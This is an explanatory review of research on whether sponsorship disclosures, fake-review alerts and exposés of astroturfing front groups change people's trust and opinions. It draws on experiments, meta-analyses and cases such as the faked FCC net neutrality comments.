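For influencer posts, the average discount may be close to zero. In *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024) pooled 251 papers, including several dozen results on disclosure. Disclosing payment to followers clearly increased their persuasion knowledge (.36), but its average effects on attitudes (−.01), engagement with the post (.01) and intention to buy (.06) were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Credibility rose slightly (.10), with a margin of error from −.19 to .39. The pooled papers provided no results on whether disclosure changes actual purchases or sales.

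Pan and colleagues suggest that consumers now accept disclosures as a routine part of influencer marketing. That would fit the weakening over time that Eisend and colleagues found. The newer estimate doesn't replace the older one, however, because the older one also covers films, television and print, where audiences may not expect paid messages.

The near-zero average effect on credibility probably combines large effects in opposite directions. Pan and colleagues estimate that 99% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Some influencers probably lose trust when they disclose a payment, while others gain it.

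The gains could come from seeming candid. Pan and colleagues, citing a 2016 study by Hwang and Jeong, suggest that disclosure makes influencers appear more open and honest. Similarly, Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites evidence that managers who volunteer bad news about future earnings seem more credible, at least in the short term. A payment can also look like a mark of quality. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) notes that patients may take a doctor's payments from industry as a sign of professional standing. An influencer's followers might see a well-known sponsor the same way.

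If candour earns the trust, only people who volunteer the information should benefit. Shaka Smith, who opened his video for Steyer with "This is an ad", might benefit. The TikTok user who added a disclaimer only after Becerra's supporters complained probably would not, nor would someone whose payment a journalist uncovered. The pooled figures don't separate these cases.

The effect also seems to depend on the product. Disclosure slightly improved attitudes to things people buy partly to express who they are, such as clothes (.12), and slightly worsened attitudes to practical things, such as detergent (−.08).

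### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

So far the message has been the same with or without a label. In real life the speaker also knows about the disclosure and may change what she says because of it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

Some participants, the estimators, guessed how much money was in a jar and earned more the closer they came. Others, the advisers, had better information about the jar and suggested a value to the estimators. In one condition, advisers earned whatever their estimators earned, so both wanted an accurate guess. In the other two, advisers earned more when their estimators guessed too high. Estimators learned of this conflict of interest in only one of those two conditions, from a handwritten note that came with the advice.

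Loewenstein and colleagues write that advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Suppose a jar holds $10. An adviser with a secret conflict says $12, and the estimator believes it. If the conflict is disclosed, the adviser says $15 and the estimator takes off $2, so her guess of $13 is further from the truth even though she was more sceptical. In the experiment, disclosure left the estimators with less money and the advisers with more.

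The researchers proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect the listener to discount their advice, so they inflate it. They may also feel that misleading someone is less wrong once she has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down for fear of being obvious. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, as participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. In the same paper, people guessing house prices from a conflicted expert's advice also did worse when they knew about the conflict.

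Estimators discount too little partly because it is hard to know how much to discount. An adviser's number also acts as an anchor, pulling their guesses towards it. Cain describes an experiment in which people worked out a "date" from the last digits of their own telephone number, then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The meaningless date influenced their guesses. An adviser's figure contains at least some information, so it should be even harder to ignore.

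In later experiments, the same group found that disclosure can make people trust advice less but follow it more. Participants chose between two dice that offered different prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers stood to gain if the chooser picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended that die, 52% of choosers complied if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81% complied if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who were told about the conflict said they trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser. They also found it awkward to refuse, because refusing would imply they thought the adviser was corrupt.

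The pressure eased when choosers decided in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict secretly from someone other than the adviser. A person scrolling through posts alone is much like someone choosing in private, so the extra compliance probably matters more for doctors, financial advisers and friends selling to friends than for influencers with thousands of followers. But the exaggeration could easily carry over to influencers, who may feel freer to overpraise a product once they have written "ad" in the caption.

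In some other experiments, disclosure worked better when listeners could punish biased advisers or had many rounds to learn from. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the favourable results come from laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Bias is usually harder to see in medicine, and surely in product recommendations too. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar set-up in markets where advisers had a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

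A second opinion can help people discount biased advice, but only under strict conditions. Cain and colleagues found that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone unbiased. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if both advisers' interests were disclosed, the bad advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. These conditions are rarely all met when a shopper reads a paid review beside an honest one.

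### How long the discount lasts

Even when a label or an exposure reduces trust, the effect may wear off. In one version of this, which psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message that people first dismissed because of its source becomes more persuasive later. Carl Hovland and colleagues identified it during the Second World War by comparing American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not. The two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it.

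Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, describe two forms of evidence for a sleeper effect. In the strong form, people who heard a message from a doubtful source become more persuaded over time, and by more than any change among people who never heard it. In the weak form, their agreement only has to fall less than that of people who heard it from a trusted source. A later return to normal doesn't count if the source was so off-putting that the message backfired. For example, if an endorsement exposed as bought makes people think worse of a product than if they had never seen it, their later drift back to their original opinion is forgetting but not a sleeper effect.

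Hovland proposed that people can remember both a message and its source but stop connecting the two. In early experiments, participants could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, which didn't support the idea that they had simply forgotten it. A shopper may remember that a blender is quiet without thinking of the paid influencer who said so, even though she would remember if prompted. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues later ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when people learned about the source after the message. They explained this by suggesting that information that comes first tends to last longer.

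Researchers disagreed for decades about whether the sleeper effect was real, and a 1973 review advised them to stop looking for it. Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis found that it does occur, but only when both the arguments and the reason for doubting them make a strong first impression. The effect is larger when people are able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learn about the source after the message.

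Late disclosure produced by far the largest discount in the labelling experiments, but in the sleeper-effect experiments its effect also faded the most. A newspaper that reveals a hidden payment weeks after a campaign may therefore cause a sharp loss of trust that doesn't last unless people hear about the payment again.

Two other findings suggest that the discount is often short-lived. In *The Effects of Source Credibility*, the source mattered most to people who had no existing opinion on the subject and couldn't form one from the message. Many people who see an endorsement of an unfamiliar product or a little-known candidate are in that position. In those cases the source's influence faded quickly, with follow-up tests coming about two weeks later on average. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated product claims that came either from an advertisement or from a trustworthy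 brand-testing source. The "advertisement" label reduced credibility sharply at first, especially for plausible claims, but much less at a later test. Ratings fell overall between the two tests, however, so the gap may have narrowed because people lost confidence in the trusted claims, not because they came to believe the advertisements more.

A sleeper effect also needs a message worth remembering. A sponsored article full of reasons to buy a blender can keep persuading people after they have stopped thinking about who paid for it. A video in which a stranger says she was surprised to like a candidate contains little besides her apparent sincerity, so once viewers stop believing she is sincere, not much remains to persuade them later.

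## Do buyers see through fake and paid reviews?

Buyers mostly don't see through fake and paid reviews. The labelling experiments measured how people react when told about a payment, but fake reviews come without labels, so shoppers must work out for themselves which praise to discount. Researchers have tested how well shoppers do this using a mock shop, surveys that rewarded accurate guesses, and records of products whose sellers they had watched buying reviews.

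### A mock Amazon with one bad product

In February 2020, Akesson and colleagues asked 10,000 British adults to shop on a website that resembled Amazon. Each participant chose a category (headphones, dashboard cameras or cordless vacuum cleaners) and picked one of five products, all at the same price. Which?, a British consumer organisation that tests products, had rated one of the five a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the other three somewhere in between. Participants didn't see these ratings. Some participants later received the product they had picked, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

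The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the site, which differed in how they presented the "Don't Buy" product.

| What participants saw for the "Don't Buy" product | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Honest ratings and reviews | 10.5% |
| Rating inflated to 4.8 stars | 16.3% |
| Inflated rating and fake written reviews | 23.1% |
| Inflated rating and obviously fake written reviews | 21.5% |
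| Inflated rating, fake written reviews and an endorsement from the site | 24.7% |
| The same, plus a warning about fake reviews | 18.9% |

Inflating the worst product's star rating raised the share of people who chose it by 5.8 percentage points, or 55%. Some of this increase may have come from the product appearing higher on the page, because the site sorted products by rating. Adding fake written reviews raised the share by almost 7 more points.

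The obviously fake reviews included praise for a face cream, posted under a different type of product. Some reviewers admitted that the seller had offered them something for a good review, and others complained that it had tried to get them to change a bad one. These reviews worked about as well as the subtler fakes, and the 1.6-point gap between them is small enough to be chance. In Mayzlin's model, readers count a message against the product if they can tell that the firm wrote it. Fewer than 10.5% of people should therefore have chosen this product, but twice that share did.

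One reason is that some people didn't read the reviews. Participants in this group were 3.8 points less likely than those on the honest site to say they had read them, and they could still see the 4.8-star rating on the search page. But that can't explain why obviously fake text did about 5 points better than inflated stars alone. A likelier explanation is that the fake reviews worked partly by displacing honest criticism. The researchers had replaced the honest reviews with the fake ones, so anyone who opened the product's page saw only the absurd praise.

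To estimate how much money the bad choices cost shoppers, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people full information about the products, including the Which? test scores, and asked what they would pay for each. On average, they valued the best headphones at about £26 and the worst at about £6.50. By this measure, inflated stars and fake text together cost each participant in the mock shop about £7, which the researchers estimated at 12 cents for every dollar spent.

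The warning was a banner that said some reviews might be fake and gave tips for spotting them. It cut the loss by about 44%. However, the people it steered away from the worst product chose middling ones instead, and the share who chose the best product hardly changed. Warned participants relied a little less on star ratings and a little more on brands.

People who already distrusted Amazon's reviews also did better, losing 8 cents per dollar compared with 13 for those who trusted them. But frequent Amazon users fell for the fakes more often than occasional ones. They finished the task about 30 seconds sooner and relied more on stars and reviews. Practice may mainly have taught them to shop quickly, whereas Friestad and Wright expected people to build up persuasion knowledge over a lifetime.

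Participants weren't spending their own money, and only 60% said they had taken as much time as they normally would, so real shoppers may be more careful. But the fake reviews did slightly more damage for vacuum cleaners, the most expensive category, where extra care should have shown up.

### Knowing that fakes exist but not where

Gandhi and colleagues found that shoppers have a fair idea of how common fake reviews are but little idea which products have them, which they would need to know to discount the reviews accurately. The researchers could check this because they had identified about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had recruited paid reviewers in private Facebook groups.

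*The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023), a set of slides on an early stage of the project, describes a survey of 401 people. Each person looked at ten product pages from categories they shopped in and estimated the chance that the seller had bought reviews. They were paid based on their accuracy. The researchers randomly varied the star rating and the number of reviews on the pages to see what made people suspicious.

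Only 17% of people fully trusted reviews, but the others often suspected the wrong products. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, they were especially wary of five-star ratings, which are an unreliable sign of cheating. They paid little attention to the number of reviews, although a large number is one of the best signs that a rating is credible. Participants thought they could recognise fakes by their wording, but reading the reviews did not improve their accuracy. Reading an AI-written summary instead may be worse, since *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* finds that these summaries make the sentiments of fake reviews more prominent.

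A shopper who knows roughly how many products have bought reviews, but not which ones, can only take the same amount off every rating. Suppose a third of the vacuum cleaners rated 4.5 stars would be rated 3.5 without bought reviews, and the rest deserve their 4.5. Her best guess for any of them is about 4.2 stars, which is correct on average but 0.7 too high for those with bought reviews and 0.3 too low for the rest.

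### Misinformation and mistrust

Gandhi and colleagues treat these two errors as separate effects of fake reviews. Misinformation is the false impression that fake reviews give of the product they praise. Mistrust is a general loss of confidence in ratings, and it can distort a market even if nobody there has bought a review. Mistrust is an example of spillover, in which dishonest endorsers make buyers trust honest ones less.

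Fake reviews and shoppers' mistrust of reviews both change prices. A seller with fake reviews can charge more because its product looks better, and honest rivals have to cut their prices to compete. Mistrust makes it harder for any product to stand out by its rating, so sellers compete more on price, which benefits shoppers.

The researchers estimated how demand on Amazon responds to price and apparent quality, then simulated markets with and without each effect. The table shows preliminary results from the 2023 slides, measured as changes from a market with neither fake reviews nor suspicion.

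| Simulated market | Consumer welfare | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, but shoppers trust ratings (misinformation only) | −0.7% | +2.3% |
| No fake reviews, but shoppers suspect them (mistrust only) | +0.4% | −2.8% |
| Fake reviews and suspicion | −0.2% | −0.2% |

In these early figures, shoppers gained slightly from mistrust alone because prices fell. But in the 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues find that mistrust also leads people to buy the wrong things, and that lower prices offset most of this harm. Most of the loss to consumers comes from misinformation.

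UCLA Anderson Review reports that sellers who use fake reviews sell an average of 27.2% more units, even though they charge more. Honest sellers sell 4.4% fewer units and also lower their prices. Mistrust hurts honest sellers more than it hurts shoppers.

The 2024 draft of the paper put the net loss to consumers at about 24 cents, or 1% of the median purchase price, far below the 12 cents per dollar in the mock shop. In the mock shop, the fakes always promoted the worst of five products and prices couldn't change. On Amazon, cheating products are not always the worst available, and honest sellers respond by cutting prices. The mock shop therefore shows how much harm well-placed fakes can do, while the Amazon model gives a better idea of the average harm.

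### Why platforms have weak reasons to act

A platform that takes a commission on each sale earns more when fake reviews mislead shoppers and less when shoppers distrust its ratings. If it quietly deletes fake reviews, it loses the extra sales they generated, and shoppers go on distrusting the ratings because they don't know the ratings have improved. This change, from the last row of the table to the one above it, costs the platform about 2.6% of its revenue. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Amazon now removes fake reviews quietly, and in the model this policy hurts the platform's short-run revenue the most. The most profitable strategy would be to convince the public that the platform polices reviews strictly, while removing only enough fakes to make this believable.

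Gandhi and colleagues have changed their minds about whether a platform would gain from eliminating fake reviews and the suspicion they cause. In their December 2024 draft, they estimated that Amazon would lose a little revenue by doing so. In the 2025 version, they conclude that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform", as the preliminary figures from 2023 also suggested, but only by a fraction of a percent. Because the estimate changed sign between drafts, the true effect is probably close to zero. Even if the later version is right, a platform's long-term interest in honest reviews may not outweigh the immediate cost of enforcing them.

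### Announcing the fraud

Since 2012, Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, has posted 90-day alerts on the pages of some businesses it has caught manipulating their reviews. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026), in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, compared 4,963 businesses that received alerts with others on Yelp. The new ratings these 4,963 businesses received rose gradually for almost four years before the alert, to a peak about 0.3 stars above normal. When the alert appeared, their new ratings dropped back to normal and stayed there for the next three years.

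Watson and colleagues interpret the drop in ratings partly as a penalty from customers. But ratings only fell back to the level expected without fake reviews, so the business may simply have stopped buying them.

Their experiment gives better evidence of a penalty. About 300 people looked at a café's Yelp page, and half of them first saw an alert that someone had offered payment for reviews. Those who saw the alert were less inclined to choose or recommend the café (4.3 on a seven-point scale, against 4.8). They expected its reviews to be less trustworthy, and fewer of them read any (65%, against 78%). They also thought better of Yelp, though the questions made this likely. One asked whether Yelp "deserves praise" for protecting consumers, and only the people shown the alert had just seen Yelp trying to protect them.

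Alerting shoppers to fake reviews can hurt a seller even when the alert says the fakes have been removed. Watson and Kirmani (2022), in *Red Flag! The Consequences of Alerting Consumers to Fake Reviews*, had 234 people choose which of two brands of fruit snacks to receive. Without an alert, 79% took the brand with the slightly higher rating. When a notice said that the site had found and deleted fake positive reviews of that brand, only 29% did. Participants suspected that the remaining rating was still inflated, although deleting the fakes would have made it more reliable. They also thought the company more likely to cheat its customers or lie about its ingredients. The drop was so large partly because the snacks were almost identical, with ratings of 4.3 and 4.2, so people gave up little by switching.

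Reviewers' own admissions of payment had little effect in the mock shop, where people had to open the product's page, read the reviews and draw the conclusion themselves. An alert had more effect, perhaps because it spares people that work and comes from the platform, which has seen more of the evidence.

Alerts therefore correct misinformation, but they may increase mistrust. In the fruit snack experiment, people who saw an alert became slightly more suspicious of online reviews in general. Watson and colleagues also doubt that their findings apply to retailers. Yelp makes most of its money from advertising, whereas Amazon earns a commission on the sales that an alert would discourage.

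### What buyers learn from using the product

Buyers who can't spot a fake review can still tell whether a product works once they use it. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked products before, during and after their sellers bought reviews, so it shows what happens once people use products with paid reviews.

*Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) reports that on an average day in 2020 there were about 23 Facebook groups for trading fake Amazon reviews, with some 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and then got the money back through PayPal. Since the purchase was real, Amazon marked the review as coming from a verified buyer. Most sellers paid no fee on top of the refund, so the main cost of a fake review was making the product.

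Fake reviews pay off more easily for products that cost less to make. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19.40, including tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in two or three more customers. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24.40 and a sale earns only $3, so the seller needs about eight more customers. When two products sell at the same price, the one that cost less to make is often worse, so the seller of the worse product often has more reason to buy fake reviews.

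After a seller began buying fake reviews, the average rating in new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Some sellers also cut prices or advertised more during this time, so to isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a brief period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the purge didn't get the usual boost. Comparing them with other products whose sellers bought reviews showed that the fake reviews themselves had raised sales.

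After sellers stopped buying reviews, their sales fell and their ratings ended up lower than when the campaign started. The share of one-star reviews rose by 70%, and these reviews focused on the product's quality. The increase was sharpest for new products. Sherry He and colleagues conclude that most of the products that buy reviews are of low quality. This is evidence against Dellarocas's hopeful case, in which better firms manipulate more.

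One-star reviews are an imperfect measure of quality, because a buyer who expected a 4.5-star product may judge a mediocre one more harshly than somebody who expected little. The products in the study started with good ratings, 4.4 stars on average, although earlier campaigns that the researchers didn't see may have helped raise them. Most of the sellers were little-known firms, many of them in China, so well-known brands may behave differently.

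Still, buyers' experience of the product limits how long bought praise works. This takes time, because enough disappointed buyers have to post about it for others to notice. Amazon eventually removed about half of the reviews of these products, but took more than 100 days on average. The seller of the $25 product, who needs only two or three extra sales per fake review, may have made a profit long before then.

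Buyers can't check some claims by using the product. Someone whose vacuum cleaner doesn't pick up dust finds out in an afternoon, but someone who takes a supplement to prevent an illness, and stays well, can't tell whether it did anything. Political claims are even harder to check, because a voter who backed Steyer because of the "so-cal girlypop" could never compare California under him with California under Becerra. If nobody uncovers the payment, she may never find a reason to discount what she heard.

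## What do experiments show about exposed front groups?

When people learn about the payment, they think less of the front group and the company behind it, but they are slower to give up the opinion the group gave them. A sponsor usually cares more about that opinion than about being liked, and it can abandon a discredited front group and start another.

### Before and after an exposé

In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007), Pfau, Haigh and colleagues followed 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest through a month-long campaign and its exposure. They chose three real organisations that they classed as front groups, with names that suggested the opposite of what the groups lobbied for. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed federal limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of drug prices, and Keep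 America Beautiful opposed anti-litter regulation.

Each student considered one issue on which they already favoured government action. In the first week, the students gave their opinion of that action, of the front group and of one of its corporate sponsors (ExxonMobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola), without learning that the group and the sponsor were connected. In the second week, 116 of them read a general warning about front groups and the other 88 read an unrelated article. In the third week, everyone read a press release from the front group that didn't mention the sponsor. In the fourth, everyone read a news story that named the sponsor and explained what the group really wanted.

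| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Before the campaign | After the press release | After the exposé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action, all students | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Support among the 88 who had no warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Support among the 116 who had a warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

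The exposé lowered the front group's credibility by almost a full point, or about 0.86 standard deviations. This is more than three times the average effect of a sponsorship label and close to the effect of labels that appear after the content. Both the group and its sponsor ended up well below their starting points, though the press release had not significantly changed the sponsor's standing. Before reading anything from the front groups, students had rated them above the middle of the scale, presumably because the groups' names sounded public-spirited.

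Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure "totally negates" a front group's influence, because average support for government action returned almost to its original level. But most of the students in that average had read the warning, which most people who come across a real front group haven't. The students who hadn't read it lost 0.38 points of support after the press release and regained only 0.14 after the exposé. In a group of 88, a gain that small could be chance. These students ended with a low opinion of the front group but kept much of the change of mind it had produced.

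Even this reading is uncertain, because every student read both the press release and the exposé. For each issue, the researchers picked students who had scored high on it, and people with unusually high scores tend to score a little lower the next time anyway. Support may also have recovered partly because a week had passed. Pfau and colleagues expected opinions formed with so little thought to be short-lived.

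### Distrusting a website and believing it anyway

In a 2011 experiment, Charles Cho and colleagues found that naming a corporate funder had no significant effect on what people believed. According to *The Science of Astroturfing*, an article on DeSmog, a website critical of the fossil fuel lobby, they built websites about global warming for an invented organisation called Climate Clarity and tested them on more than 200 undergraduates. Some students saw a grassroots version, with pages such as "Why act now?", and others saw an astroturf version, with pages such as "Myths/facts". The researchers based the content of both on real sites. They also varied the funding statement, which named donations, ExxonMobil or a body called the Conservation Heritage Fund as the source. Some students saw no funding statement.

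Students trusted the astroturf message less than the grassroots one. Even so, those who read the astroturf message were more likely to think the science was uncertain and to question whether humans were causing global warming. It had the most influence on students who cared least about climate change.

Cho and colleagues compared people who read an astroturf site with people who read a grassroots site, so part of the gap may exist because the grassroots site made its readers more certain. The two sites also made different claims, and the same text from an honest group of sceptics might have had the same effect. The funding statement was the study's test of whether knowing the sponsor matters, and it made no difference.

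DeSmog suspects that the test was too weak. It is unclear what the name ExxonMobil meant to the students, and a real exposé usually comes with far more detail and outrage. Some students may also have missed the statement, as readers often miss sponsorship labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readers respond to a disclosure line at the bottom of a page than of how they respond to a scandal.

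People can distrust a front group and still be persuaded by it because it offers arguments as well as its word, and an argument can be sound whoever pays for it. Readers who can't judge the arguments themselves should allow for the sponsor having picked only those that suit it, but this takes effort, and the least interested readers are unlikely to make it. Any allowance they do make may also fade over time, as in the sleeper effect.

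### The payment or the concealment

Separating the effect of payment from that of concealment requires comparing people who learn of a payment from an exposé with people who learn of it from the sponsor. *Risk Too Much to Gain Too Little*, a master's thesis by Andreu Perez (2018), made this comparison with 508 Americans recruited online.

The participants read two pieces of real astroturfing. One was the transcript of a video in which a professor played down the harm from junk food and sugary drinks and said exercise was what mattered. He was speaking for a network that Coca-Cola had paid to create. The other was a post from *Walmarting Across America*, a travel blog by a couple who slept in Walmart's car parks and praised its staff. Walmart was secretly paying for the trip. A third of the participants read only these texts. Another third also read a statement that the company had sponsored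 the texts, and the rest read a report revealing the secret payment.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Payment hidden | Payment disclosed | Payment exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of Coca-Cola | 3.15 | 3.26 | 2.86 |
| Credibility of Walmart | 3.25 | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Attitude to Coca-Cola | 2.92 | 2.95 | 2.54 |
| Attitude to Walmart | 3.17 | 3.12 | 2.76 |

Disclosure did not measurably lower these ratings of the companies, while exposure lowered all four by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. People were also more willing to speak badly of both companies after an exposé than when the payment stayed hidden. This suggests that people objected more to the concealment than to the payment. Andreu Perez concludes that a company that hides its role gains very little and takes a large risk.

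Two features of the design make the contrast look clearer than it is. Some participants couldn't tell the disclosed version from the hidden one, so disclosure may have seemed harmless partly because they missed it. The exposé of Coca-Cola also revealed both the payment and the professor's lack of supporting data, which gave readers a reason to think less of the company even if the secrecy didn't bother them.

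People's intention to buy the companies' products was the same in all three groups. Most Americans already know whether they like Coca-Cola, and a story about a deceptive video doesn't change how it tastes. The video was meant to persuade people of what the professor said about exercise, but Andreu Perez didn't ask whether participants still believed it.

Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, also found a large loss of trust, this time in a lobby. They adapted a Swiss case from before a 2013 referendum on executive pay. A public relations firm ran the business lobby's campaign, and a student job agency working for it had offered students work posing as "critical citizens" in online comments. The lobby denied any involvement, and the firm and the agency said they had acted on their own.

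The researchers moved the story to an invented country, "Ikmania", and gave it to business students at a German university. Some students read a version with astroturfing, and others read one in which the lobby campaigned openly alongside a student association. After exclusions, 82 responses remained. On a seven-point scale, trust in the organisation averaged 2.82 in the astroturfing version and 3.58 in the open one, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Ratings of its authenticity differed less (3.30 against 3.74), and that difference was just short of statistical significance.

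The lobby denied everything in the story, but this evidently didn't protect it. However, the students read about the fake comments without reading the comments themselves, so the comments hadn't persuaded them of anything that the exposure could undo. They also had to stay on the page for at least three minutes, much longer than most people would spend on a news item about lobbying.

### Do honest groups lose trust too?

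Readers could be rational to trust honest groups less after a front group is exposed. Suppose a reader believes that 10% of advocacy groups are fronts and raises her estimate to 30% after a scandal. Suppose also that an honest group judges policies as the honest endorser in the earlier example judged products, supporting 80% of good ones and 20% of bad ones. Before the scandal, the group's support would raise her estimate of the chance that a policy is good from 50% to about 75%. Afterwards, it would raise it to only 66%, although the group has done nothing wrong and she has learned nothing new about it.

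In *Poisoning the Well*, Walker and Le (2022) start from the common view in sociology that people usually trust advocacy organisations to genuinely act for those they represent. They conclude that astroturfing harms this trust.

In Lock and Seele's experiment, even the lobby that campaigned openly scored below the middle of the trust scale. They suggest that familiarity with astroturfing may have made people suspicious of genuine campaigns. Students who thought astroturfing was common in Germany also trusted the organisation less, whichever version they had read.

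This is weak evidence of spillover. The "honest" campaigner in the story was a business lobby spending €8 million to defend golden parachutes for executives, and a student could distrust it without having heard of astroturfing. The link between trust and perceived frequency is only a correlation, and it explains about a tenth of the differences in trust. A generally cynical student would probably give low trust ratings and also assume that lobbying tricks are common. A better test would expose one group, ask readers about an unconnected group, and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't read the exposé.

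If spillover is real, exposing a front group also hurts its opponents. Residents who organise against a factory need people to believe that they are residents. A sponsor caught inventing local support for the factory loses credibility, but the residents may lose some too.

### Warning people in advance

People who have been warned to expect a front group may be harder to persuade. Psychologists call this kind of preparation inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. People learn that somebody will try to change their minds, and they practise on a weak form of the arguments.

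Some students in Pfau's experiment read a warning headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead". It described front groups in general, not the specific arguments that came a week later. The researchers attributed the warning to Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, an invented group with an appealing name. As the first table shows, support for government action fell by 0.17 points among the warned students and by 0.38 among those who had no warning. By the end of the month, the warned students were slightly more supportive than when they started.

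The warning had a modest benefit, accounting for 2% to 3% of the differences in students' opinions. The gap just after the press release was borderline statistically significant, but the evidence for the later gap is stronger. All the students had also written down arguments against their own view and replies to them. This exercise probably helped the warned students more, and few people would do it after seeing a warning online.

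The warning did not significantly change what students thought of the front group, but warned students were less influenced by its message. Cho's readers distrusted the astroturf site and were influenced by it anyway. In both experiments, people's opinion of the source was a poor predictor of how much the message influenced them.

In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020) tested warnings against a different kind of astroturfing, online comments that pose as the views of ordinary people. In the largest of these experiments, they showed pro-Russian comments of this kind to 2,353 people and tried three kinds of inoculation. The results were less encouraging. The comments could change people's political opinions, according to a summary by EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation. Inoculation worked only if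 it rebutted the exact argument the comments later made, and people soon forgot it.

Fake comments can mislead people about how popular a view is, as well as whether it is right. In a companion paper, *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl found that a few comments were enough to shift readers' impressions of public opinion in the direction the comments favoured. Again, only a rebuttal of the same arguments gave any protection, and only briefly. Even genuine comments from a handful of strangers are weak evidence of what a whole country thinks.

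These findings conflict with Pfau's. Pfau and colleagues cite a long series of studies in which general warnings worked as well as specific ones, and their own general warning still seemed to help two weeks later. The results may differ because Pfau's team chose students who already held the opinion under attack, while people with no firm view on a foreign conflict have less of an opinion to defend. The larger sample makes the discouraging result harder to dismiss, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that neither really refutes the other.

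If only specific rebuttals work, whoever issues the warning has to know the front group's arguments in advance. That may be feasible when an industry has used the same arguments for decades, but it is much harder with a new campaign. Because the protection fades, people would also need to hear the rebuttal again for as long as the campaign went on.

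## Has exposure defeated real campaigns?

Exposure has embarrassed sponsors more often than it has defeated them. In two of the best-documented American cases, officials voted before the public learned who was behind the campaign. In a third, the sponsor lost, but it also had many other problems.

| Campaign | Decision | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments against rules for internet providers | 2017 | 2019 to 2021 | The sponsor won, and the exposure didn't reverse the decision |
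| Emails against clean-air rules in Southern California | June 2025 | February 2026 | The sponsor won, and the agency set no date to reconsider |
| A citizens' group defending Walmart | None in particular | From 2005, during the campaign | Walmart took over the group openly |
| Text messages in favour of police cameras in Knoxville, Tennessee | August 2026 | July 2026 by a resident, September 2026 by the press | The sponsor lost |
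| Influencer posts in favour of selling Nvidia's chips to China | Some sales already approved | November 2026 | Too early to tell |

### Exposed after the vote

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. Before the repeal, it received more than 22 million public comments, a record. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. According to WNKY's *NY AG*, over 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign by an industry group, Broadband for America, which paid $4.2 million for them, or about 50 cents each. Congress also received half a million fake letters.

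Broadband for America's members include AT&T and Comcast, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The industry hid its role so that the comments would look like what the attorney general called "genuine, unpaid public support" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*). It had hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers, and these firms made the comments up. A contractor who has to deliver millions of names has an obvious reason to invent some. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so they may not have known that the comments were forged, though sponsors also have an obvious reason not to ask.

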